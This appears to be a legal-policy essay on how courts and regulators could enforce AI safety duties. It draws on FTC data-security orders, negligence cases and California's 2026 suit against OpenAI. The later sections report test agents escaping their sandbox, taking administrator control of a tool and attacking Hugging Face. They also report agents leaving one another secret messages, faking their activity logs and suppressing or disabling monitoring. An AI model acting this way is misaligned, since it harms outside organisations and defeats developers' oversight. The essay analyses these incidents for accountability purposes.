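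The court also objected that HHS had enforced its rules unevenly. HHS had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients from one of its employees. The department said that it judges each case on its own facts. But an agency must "treat like cases alike" or explain why it hasn't, and HHS had offered no explanation. Its administrative law judge had refused to compare penalties. Finally, HHS had capped penalties for violations of the same requirement at $1.5 million a year, although Congress had set the cap at $100,000 for violations that did not involve willful neglect.

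Uneven enforcement could matter a great deal in AI because there are so few frontier developers that everyone will notice how a regulator treats each one. An agency that fined one company for an open internet connection but not another would need to point to a real difference between them, such as a warning the first company had ignored. This need to justify different treatment applies to federal agencies that impose their own fines. State attorneys general have to ask a court for penalties under the AI safety laws, so a developer would have to make the comparison to the judge.

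### How the FTC rewrote its orders

In 2019 the FTC overhauled an order template it had used, with small changes, since its 2002 settlement with Microsoft. Smith (2020), then director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, explained the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* and mentioned the *LabMD* decision as one influence.

The new orders name particular safeguards, chosen to address the failures described in the complaint. Of the 14 orders in DFRLab's study that came after *LabMD*, 12 require penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the company's systems. Eight require limits on who can access data, seven require records of that access, six require multifactor authentication, and three require reviews of software code.

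The FTC also made outside assessments stricter. Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, keep their documents and give them to the FTC on request. The agency approves each assessor and can reject one who has done a poor job. Its 2025 order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, published as *Decision and Order*, bars the assessor from relying primarily on what managers say and requires a statement of how many hours each member of the assessment team worked.

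A senior officer must now also certify every year that the company is complying, and the company must present its security program to its board. Smith expects this to make managers collect detailed information before they sign. A study Smith cites found that breaches were about 35% less likely when top management included a security or technology executive, although companies that promote such people may also be more careful in other ways. In 2023 the FTC went further with Drizly's chief executive. According to DFRLab, for ten years he must set up a security program at any company he runs or controls that collects data on more than 25,000 people.

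The difference is easiest to see in the clause on testing, which appears in both the LabMD order and the GoDaddy order.

| | LabMD order, 2016 | GoDaddy order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | "regular testing or monitoring of the effectiveness of the safeguards' key controls" | Scan its networks for weaknesses "at least once daily", run a penetration test "at least once every 12 months", and test affected systems within 120 days of a reportable breach |
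| What the FTC would have to prove | That the testing was not regular enough, or did not cover the key controls | That a scan or a test is missing |

If the missing measure in Tjoflat's hypothetical were a daily scan, the GoDaddy order would settle whether the company had to run it. The hearing would be about the company's scan logs, and neither side would need an expert on what counts as reasonable.

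Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, doubt that the new orders would hold up much better in court. They found that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the security requirements in the 2019 orders, and that the FTC now listed what a company must do "at a minimum". Because the list is only a minimum, a company still can't tell what more the FTC might demand. If the agency did demand more, it would have to argue that the extra measure was reasonable, which would again require expert testimony.

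They are right about any measure that an order doesn't list, but a court could still enforce the listed ones. The LabMD order didn't include a daily scan or yearly penetration test that a court could have enforced separately. GoDaddy's order does require scans, so a judge who found "at a minimum" too vague could still penalize the company for skipping them.

The FTC has also kept the broader duty. Its newer orders still tell companies to identify their risks and control them, and the final Illuminate order, according to the FTC's summary, requires the company to delete data that is "not reasonably needed". A court might refuse to enforce these parts, but few companies will ask it to. Milch and Bieler note that companies that settle routinely waive their right to appeal. The waiver doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the FTC may still have to prove a violation years later.

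Specific orders also go out of date. Crowell & Moring pointed out in 2018 that detailed technical requirements fit badly with orders that last twenty years, and suggested shorter orders or an earlier end date for the technical parts. The FTC has since cut the term to ten years for Illuminate and for Nomad, the cryptocurrency company. GoDaddy's order runs for twenty years but lets the company change how its staff log in. The order requires phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, but the company may switch to another widely adopted method that is at least as secure if the person in charge of security approves it in writing and documents why it qualifies.

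### Two injunctions against an AI developer

Suppose a court finds that a developer carelessly left its hacking tests connected to the internet, and that nobody was watching when its agents broke into another company's computers. A regulator that copied the LabMD order might ask for this injunction:

> The developer shall maintain a comprehensive testing program reasonably designed to keep AI agents out of other people's computers, with safeguards appropriate to its models' capabilities.

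This version would probably fail. If the developer later ran a test without live monitoring, its expert could testify that monitoring wasn't necessary and point out that AISI, a government body, hadn't used it. The regulator's expert would disagree, but the injunction doesn't mention monitoring.

A version modeled on the GoDaddy order would be more likely to hold:

> For five years, the developer shall:
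>
> 1. run every hacking test in an environment whose only outside connection is to the model's own programming interface;
> 2. check for other connections within the hour before each test, and record the check;
> 3. have an employee watch each test live and stop it within five minutes if an agent reaches any other outside computer;
> 4. pay an assessor approved by the Attorney General to examine 100 randomly chosen tests each year; and
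> 5. have its chief executive certify compliance under oath each year.
>
> A "hacking test" is any exercise in which the developer instructs an AI agent to find or exploit a weakness in a computer system. The developer may replace the method in item 1 with one at least as secure if its head of security first approves the change and explains it in writing.

The regulator could prove a violation from the network settings or from a missing record. Item 1 covers every test, so the developer couldn't use M.D. Anderson's defense that it had a mechanism and three people failed to follow it. It also couldn't easily claim that it was unable to comply, because Anthropic already asks its outside testers for similar precautions. The order's last sentence brings back some room for argument, since experts may disagree about whether a new method is "at least as secure". But they would be comparing it with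 a known method, and a developer that switched without a written explanation would clearly have violated the order.

A regulator that wants a broader injunction might borrow from the Nomad order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* quotes its requirement that the company have "a way to quickly pause or limit" any system that allows irrevocable actions, such as unrecoverable transfers of funds, if the system "exhibits unexpected behavior". This requirement would suit AI agents well, but a court might find "quickly" and "unexpected" too vague. The five-minute limit in item 3 is cruder but easier to enforce.

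The specific injunction leaves a lot uncovered. If an agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw and the employee stopped the test in time, the developer would have complied, whatever the agent had done in those five minutes. If an agent broke into a computer during an ordinary programming task, the injunction wouldn't apply. The regulator could ask the court to add new requirements, but the developer would be entitled to notice and a hearing first, and its models might change considerably in the meantime.

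A regulator also has to know the right precaution before it can put one in an injunction. It does for hacking tests. Before a model is released, it could ask the court to order definite steps, such as a month of outside testing and a written report, but an order to release only "reasonably safe" models would be too vague to enforce, like the order in LabMD. An open-ended standard in a statute is most useful for release decisions, but it is also hardest to turn into an injunction for them.

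A legislature can partly solve this problem by allowing fines for a first violation of the open-ended duty itself, as SB 1047 would have done in some cases. The regulator could then use injunctions to require precautions it already knows about, and bring a new case when a developer is careless in some other way. The FTC can also bring new cases, but companies have much less reason to fear them because a first violation carries no fine.

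## How could anyone prove that an AI developer fell short?

A court can't fine a developer or issue an injunction until someone proves a breach. Under a duty of reasonable care, proving a breach means comparing what the developer did with what a careful developer would have done, which requires a judgment about risk.

### Learned Hand's formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a crowded Manhattan pier, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. He later made up a story to explain his absence. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame.

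Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the loss if it did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner is careless if they leave out a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent (*B* < *P* × *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could pay $2 million a year for people to watch every hacking test and stop any agent that escapes. An escape could cause $500 million of damage. Monitoring wouldn't remove the danger completely, so *P* is how much it lowers the yearly chance of that damage. If it lowers that chance from 1.2% to 0.2%, then *P* is 1% and monitoring prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. That is more than the $2 million it costs, so the developer should pay for it.

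Suppose the developer's expert thinks monitoring lowers the yearly chance by only 1 in 10,000. That is a hundredth of the other estimate, and it reverses the answer.

| How much monitoring lowers the yearly chance | Expected harm prevented per year | Does the developer owe $2 million of monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 250 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | No |
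| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | No |

Both experts could be competent, because nobody has seen enough escapes to measure how often they cause serious damage. A judge who found the two equally believable might average their estimates, which gives about 0.5%. Monitoring would then prevent about $2.5 million of expected harm, and the developer would have a duty to do it. But if a third believable expert said 1 in 1,000, the average would fall to 0.37% and the expected harm prevented to $1.85 million, so the developer would win.

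A plaintiff can avoid much of this argument by pointing to a cheaper precaution. If checking the internet connection before each test costs $20,000 a year and lowers the risk by the same amount, the developer is obliged to do it even on the lowest estimate. The FTC similarly stressed in its data security complaints that a fix was cheap or free.

The formula is more useful for organizing the argument than for calculating the result. Hand put no numbers into it. The court held only that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, in a busy wartime harbor, and it left open whether one had to be there at night. Jurors don't normally get a formula either. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier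 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Common practice is evidence, not a defense

A developer that didn't monitor its tests might answer that its competitors didn't either. Tugboat owners could have given a similar answer about radios in 1928, when two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so both missed a forecast of stronger winds. Other tugs on the same route received weather reports and took shelter.

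In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking working radios, although only one towing line supplied them. The court accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but said that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. It wrote that some precautions matter so much that a company is at fault for omitting them even if all its competitors do too. AISI's argument that its internet access was common practice would therefore count in its favor but not settle the matter.

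Another line in the opinion could be even worse for developers. Because some tug owners had thought radios necessary, the court was willing to say that they were right and the others "too slack". Taken literally, this would let the most cautious developer set the legal minimum for all its competitors. But the court had also found that a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection, so a competitor's expensive or unproven safeguard should carry less weight.

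Falling below common practice is harder to defend. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, goes further, describing voluntary documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as becoming "de facto legal requirements". This seems premature, because the older decisions that Fryc cites on the standard of care involve a school district and a cruise line. NIST's framework also mostly covers how to organize risk management, so a developer could follow it and still disagree with a plaintiff's expert about whether to watch a hacking test live.

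### What the general duty clause requires an agency to prove

American workplace safety law has applied an open-ended duty to unusual dangers since 1970. Its general duty clause, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that kill or seriously injure people, or probably will. A House committee explained that the clause would protect people who work in circumstances so unusual that no specific rule covers them yet.

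One of the leading cases, *National Realty*, reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1973. According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when the engine stalled on a dirt ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled over and killed him. Despite the death and the company's open-ended duty, the court rejected the citation because the government had not shown what more the company should have done to stop its employees from riding on machines. A commissioner said in OSHRC's *Granite Seabro Corp* that the government must work out and defend its own theory of the violation, because the commission that hears these disputes can't do so.

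The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) sets out four things the government must prove. A killer whale named Tilikum had pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show, and she died. OSHA had no specific rule about killer whales.

| What the government must prove | Evidence against SeaWorld | Possible evidence about a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| The workplace contained a hazard | Trainers worked in close contact with killer whales | An agent with hacking skills had a route to the internet |
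| The employer or its industry recognized the hazard | Special rules for Tilikum, incident reports, managers' warnings | The safety framework, earlier incident reports, staff warnings |
| The hazard was likely to cause, or did cause, death or serious physical harm | Brancheau's death | Very little, if the agent only got into a computer |
| A feasible precaution would have removed or greatly reduced it | Barriers and distance, which SeaWorld had already adopted for Tilikum | Isolation and live monitoring |

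The government must also show that a reasonably prudent employer would have taken the precaution named in the citation. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has explained that courts read this reasonable-person test into the clause to give employers the notice that due process requires. A legislature that copied the clause for AI would have to widen the third element, because AI incidents may cause serious losses without physically hurting anyone.

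SeaWorld argued that its training and safety program had controlled the risk. The court instead took the program as evidence that SeaWorld knew Tilikum was dangerous, because it banned trainers from swimming with the whale and let only experienced trainers work with him from the poolside. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer's framework. A company that writes four pages about the danger of agents escaping can't easily claim that nobody had recognized the danger. It would gain little by leaving those pages out, because the government can rely on what the rest of the industry recognized.

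The precaution also has to be likely to work. The D.C. Circuit contrasted SeaWorld's case with one against the Postal Service, in which the government wanted letter carriers to wear different reflective clothing in the dark. The government lost that case because it hadn't shown that the change would have helped.

After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld began keeping its trainers farther from Tilikum, and the government used that change to show that distance was feasible. An ordinary plaintiff would have more trouble using such evidence, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the use of a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence. The rule does allow them as proof that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility. The precautions that Anthropic listed after its agents entered other organizations' systems would therefore be easier to use against a competitor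 than against Anthropic.

Judge Kavanaugh's central question in his SeaWorld dissent was who decides that a risk is too high for "eager and willing participants" (Seyfarth, *DC Circuit Denies Review of OSHA Citation Against SeaWorld*, 2014). This objection has much less force against AI safety duties, because the people whose computers an AI agent breaks into never agreed to take part.

The case also shows how much work it takes to enforce an open-ended duty. The hearing lasted nine days, according to OSHRC's trial-level decision, and the appeal ended more than four years after Brancheau's death. The government had asked for a $70,000 penalty for a willful violation. The judge found the violation serious but not willful, and imposed a $7,000 penalty.

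### The evidence inside a developer

A lawyer suing an AI developer would probably start with the developer's safety framework. Breaking the framework can itself violate the state AI laws, but in a negligence case it is only evidence. A jury may treat the broken promise as a sign of carelessness, or it may accept that the company promised more than reasonable care requires. If the framework set the standard of care, a developer could avoid liability by promising less. The framework is most damaging if it describes both the danger and the precaution, and the records show that someone skipped the precaution. Similarly, OSHA considers a precaution feasible if an employer's own work rules suggest it or other employers have adopted it, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

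Test results can show what a developer knew. If an agent escaped its test environment in March and the company ran the same test in April without changing anything, the March report would be as damaging as SeaWorld's incident reports. Good results help the defense only if the tests were sound. The judge in the SeaWorld case gave little weight to the company's statistics on how predictably its whales behaved, because they weren't based on rigorous data. A court could treat a developer's in-house safety scores the same way.

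Warnings from staff can also help plaintiffs win punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. A jury can award them if a company knew about a serious risk and disregarded it. Plaintiffs in the first lawsuits against OpenAI allege that it overruled its safety staff. Following industry standards doesn't always prevent such an award. Fryc mentions one manufacturer that followed them but resisted safer designs to save money, and another that knew of a remaining risk and didn't warn anyone.

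Competitors' practices are now easier to discover because state laws make large developers publish their frameworks. A plaintiff could compare several frameworks and ask why one company left out a precaution that the others took. But written policies may not match what engineers do, so the plaintiff might still need a witness from a competitor.

Outside evaluators could explain all this to a jury, and from 2028 Illinois's required audits will provide another source of evidence. But Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts who are qualified and willing to testify. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Their organizations also depend on the developers to voluntarily give them access to models.

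### Secrecy, causation and disasters that haven't happened

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose too little about their safety practices for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident. A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but a victim first has to know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's system it was.

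The way a developer releases a model can make this worse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that may later connect the model to a crime, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, it may be impossible to make that connection. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the riskier form of release, although a jury could hold that choice against it.

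Even with full access to the records, a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips two weeks of testing, and its model later gives someone dangerous medical advice. The plaintiff must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Causation was easy to prove in *The T.J. Hooper* because other tugs had received weather reports and taken shelter. There may be no such comparison for a model that behaved in a way nobody had seen before.

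Courts sometimes relax this requirement. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), which Ramakrishnan also discusses, a federal appeals court ruled that a factfinder could find causation if the defendant's negligence had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. A plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness may therefore succeed with weaker evidence of causation, but this wouldn't help much if the evidence of carelessness was also weak.

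Some break-ins might leave the victim with no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging or deleting anything, so the company loses only what it spends on investigating the break-ins and protecting itself. Existing tort law doesn't cover that kind of loss, although a person who did the same thing might be committing a crime. Several of the 2026 incidents look similar.

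A regulator can sometimes act without proving causation or waiting for an injury. Under the state AI laws, for instance, it can seek a penalty because a developer violated its own framework. But if the regulator has to show that the developer's precautions against a catastrophe were unreasonable, it faces the problem with Hand's formula again, on a larger scale. If the catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, a precaution is worth $1 million if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million, and $100 million if it lowers the chance by one in ten thousand. No record of past disasters can show which estimate is closer. The regulator would do better to look for failures it can prove without estimating the risk, such as a missing test or a warning that nobody investigated.

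### Should the developer have to prove that it was careful?

European data protection law puts the burden of proof on the party with the records. In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data on millions of people appeared online. One of them, fearing misuse of the data, sued for about €510. But a Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant hadn't proved that the agency had failed to protect the data.

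The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023 (case C-340/21) that the organization holding the data has the burden of proving that its security was appropriate. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, so national courts have to examine the precautions the organization took. The organization also doesn't escape liability just because criminals caused the damage. The claimant still has to prove the damage, which can include a well-founded fear that the data will be misused.

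The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is balanced. In the monitoring example, if estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a plaintiff would probably lose because nobody could show that monitoring was worth $2 million. If the developer had to prove that monitoring was not worth $2 million, the developer would probably lose on the same evidence.

There is a good case for making a developer prove what it did, because it has the network settings, logs and test reports, and a company that kept no records shouldn't benefit from their absence. It is more troubling to make the developer prove that releasing a model was reasonable. Experts can't yet agree on how to measure the largest risks, so even a careful developer might fail. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a company in that position may become more cautious than is good for society.

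A legislature could split the burden of proof. The developer would have to show which precautions it took, and the court would assume it had not taken any it couldn't document. The regulator would still have to show that a careful developer would have done more. This would deal with secrecy without making the developer liable whenever the science is uncertain. The EU has been more hesitant about AI than about personal data, and Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

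### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower way to help plaintiffs. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, that behavior alone should be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer was careless. The plaintiff wouldn't need an expert to identify the missing precaution, though the jury could still side with the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

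Courts already draw a similar inference from the kind of accident that normally happens only through negligence. They could treat a model's behavior as a malfunction if it would have been a serious crime for a human. Breaking into an outside company's computers during a test would probably qualify. The developer could then try to show that the agent had escaped through a flaw that no reasonable precaution would have caught.

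This proposal is part of a wider argument for negligence law over stricter forms of liability. Product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took care, generally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't cover a model that escaped from an internal test or that a thief stole from a poorly protected server. Negligence covers both cases and also lets a court consider a model's benefits to the public. A developer that had to pay for all harm might withhold a useful model because it couldn't collect most of those benefits.

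Ramakrishnan's other argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. If the company is liable no matter how careful it was, either disaster bankrupts it, so it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it can survive a disaster by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and the safer release gives it a better chance of doing so. But that incentive weakens if the jury has trouble telling the two releases apart.

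The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI. He argues that some dangerous behavior emerges in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, so a court can't identify any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite that danger may itself be careless. A drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, even if it made the drug perfectly. The reply is legally convincing, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the remaining danger was too great, which strict liability would not require.

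A separate objection is that courts rule too late. The advocacy group Fathom complains in its newsletter, fathomai, that judges and juries without technical expertise decide what care required only after someone has been hurt. By then the field may have changed so much that companies can learn nothing from the decision. This is a serious problem for rulings on whether a particular model was safe to release, but a ruling that a developer should have checked its network connection would stay useful for much longer.

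Ramakrishnan concedes that liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, which is a more basic flaw. A company that tests for a risk and finds one has created evidence for a future plaintiff, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, citing research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field confirmed that thorough documentation can greatly reduce a company's liability. Both views can be right, because records help a company that acted on what it found and hurt one that didn't. But a company deciding whether to run a test doesn't yet know what it will find or how expensive the fix will be.

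Legislatures could increase the penalties for developers that remain ignorant of risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harmed someone and had failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators. Another suggestion would write the remark about "too slack" tug owners into statute, by penalizing a developer after a catastrophe if it had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable company took and that might have prevented the harm.

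In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in a newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. The 2026 article concludes that dangerous capabilities are now emerging and that liability can't be the main safeguard. Developers should have a legal duty to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, and independent experts or officials should be able to check that they do. If a developer skipped a required investigation, a regulator could prove the breach without estimating the chance of a disaster.

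## What do the first cases against AI developers show?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, because AI agents that the company was testing had broken into another company's computers. The state relied on the old, open-ended duties not to do business unfairly and not to create a public nuisance. An official had already said that SB 53, California's new AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over its chatbot, ChatGPT. As of mid-November, the press had reported no ruling in either case, so both states' claims are still allegations.

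### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on an unreleased model could hack. It ran them without the filters that restrain its public models. The agents were not supposed to have any internet connection, but they could use one internal software tool. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), pieced together what happened next from reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR, and sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes its account:

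- By May 26, agents had found a way through the tool to the internet.
- On June 26, they took administrator control of the tool.
- On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline, and on July 7 it resumed the tests.
- On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked login details to begin an attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

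If LASST's dates are right, they weaken the defense that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. An unknown flaw might excuse the first escape in May, but the attack came more than six weeks later, five days after OpenAI had taken the same tool offline. In *Wyndham*, the court thought a company's risk of liability should have been obvious after its second break-in. OpenAI could reply that in early July it didn't yet understand how far the agents had got.

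METR's investigation doesn't establish whether OpenAI was careless. According to Mission Local, the investigators examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to study how well its safeguards had worked. Their report covers what the agents did, but a court deciding that question also needs to know what OpenAI's employees knew and did.

### Why SB 53 didn't cover the break-in

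At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four things:

| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported death or injury |
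| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"; deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count | Arguable |

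The words "death or bodily injury" exclude most hacking. Agents could take over every computer at a company without meeting the third part of the definition, as long as nobody got hurt.

The fourth part is harder to rule out. METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The dispute would then be about whether the agents' behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The emergency office could say that a break-in with limited damage doesn't show this. A critic could answer that 700 agents attacking a company on their own initiative does, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

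Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the public didn't yet know about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office also told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. If the Attorney General tried to fine OpenAI for failing to report, the company could quote these officials to argue that it lacked fair notice.

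A later disclosure may fit the definition better. According to the state, OpenAI said in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The exception for evaluations wouldn't apply to agents doing ordinary work. The state would still have to show that the agents had actually deceived the company and that this increased the risk of catastrophe.

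State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible because SB 1047's reporting duty didn't depend on an injury. But a reportable incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed coverage under that bill too.

### California's two claims

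Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, writes that Attorney General Rob Bonta summarized the law for reporters as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", which is an open-ended standard.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state needs to prove only one of the three:

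- **Unlawful:** the practice breaks some other law, such as a ban on hacking.
- **Unfair:** the practice does unjustified harm. California courts haven't settled on one test for consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, some look for a conflict with a policy in existing law, and some use the FTC's three-part test.
- **Fraudulent:** the practice is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company intended this or that anyone lost money.

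To prove a public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and that the interference affected a considerable number of people. A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the value of the conduct, so it may face the same expert disagreements as under Hand's formula.

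OpenAI can argue that Hugging Face is one private company, not the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office tries to answer this by describing the tests as a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet. It adds that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

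Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company that sold opioids. The lead paint ruling helps California in its case against OpenAI, but lead was already in many thousands of homes, while the OpenAI case depends much more on what OpenAI's agents might do next.

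The complaint's title page cites only the two old laws, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 through the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law. It alleges in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and if those policies are part of the company's published safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53. Such a violation could be much easier to prove than unfairness.

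### What OpenAI admits and what the state alleges

Much of the basic account of events comes from OpenAI itself. The parties mainly dispute what the company should have foreseen and whether it told the truth.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Detection | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | It ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks |
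| Other incidents | Most cases were of low severity, with little or no impact | OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing |
| Disclosure | It has been transparent and responsive | It has withheld details of those incidents |

The state says the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's Office. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other alleged targets, including a software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another case, agents allegedly got administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys.

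The number of incidents doesn't by itself show how careful OpenAI was, because a company that runs more tests and looks harder for problems will find more of them. The timing of the incidents would be better evidence, since it could show whether OpenAI kept testing in the same way after it knew that agents were getting out.

California also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. OpenAI can justify this in part, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks if a filter makes it refuse. But removing the filter makes it more important to isolate the test. The state's case is therefore strongest on the weak test environment and the lack of monitoring.

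### OpenAI's own safety statements

The state uses OpenAI's past statements about safety in two ways. First, according to the complaint, OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it would be hard for the company to argue that nobody foresaw one. The court similarly used SeaWorld's safety program against it. Second, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and the state says those assurances were misleading.

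To prove deception, the state has to show what OpenAI said about its monitoring, what the company did, and that the difference was likely to deceive people. It doesn't have to show how much monitoring a careful developer would have done, which is the hardest question in the case. As with promises in a safety framework, deception is much easier to prove if the company's statements were precise.

If the state wins this claim, a judge could order OpenAI to stop making a false statement, but the company could comply by saying less and testing as before. OpenAI might also argue that people who use ChatGPT to write emails don't care how the company isolates its hacking tests. The state probably needs to win on unfairness or nuisance to change the tests themselves.

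The same approach could give some legal force to voluntary promises. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House to more internal oversight and independent audits. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) describes that agreement as nonbinding. But a state can sue a company that falsely claims in public to be keeping such a commitment.

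### The dispute over records

Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The state says OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says these described only some of the incidents, and in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and will continue to.

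Neither version shows whether OpenAI broke the law by withholding anything. A company can validly object to a subpoena, for example because it is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. But the dispute shows how little a regulator may know when it decides whether to sue. The state filed its complaint "based on information and belief", a common phrase in lawsuits that means the plaintiff believes its allegations but doesn't know them all firsthand.

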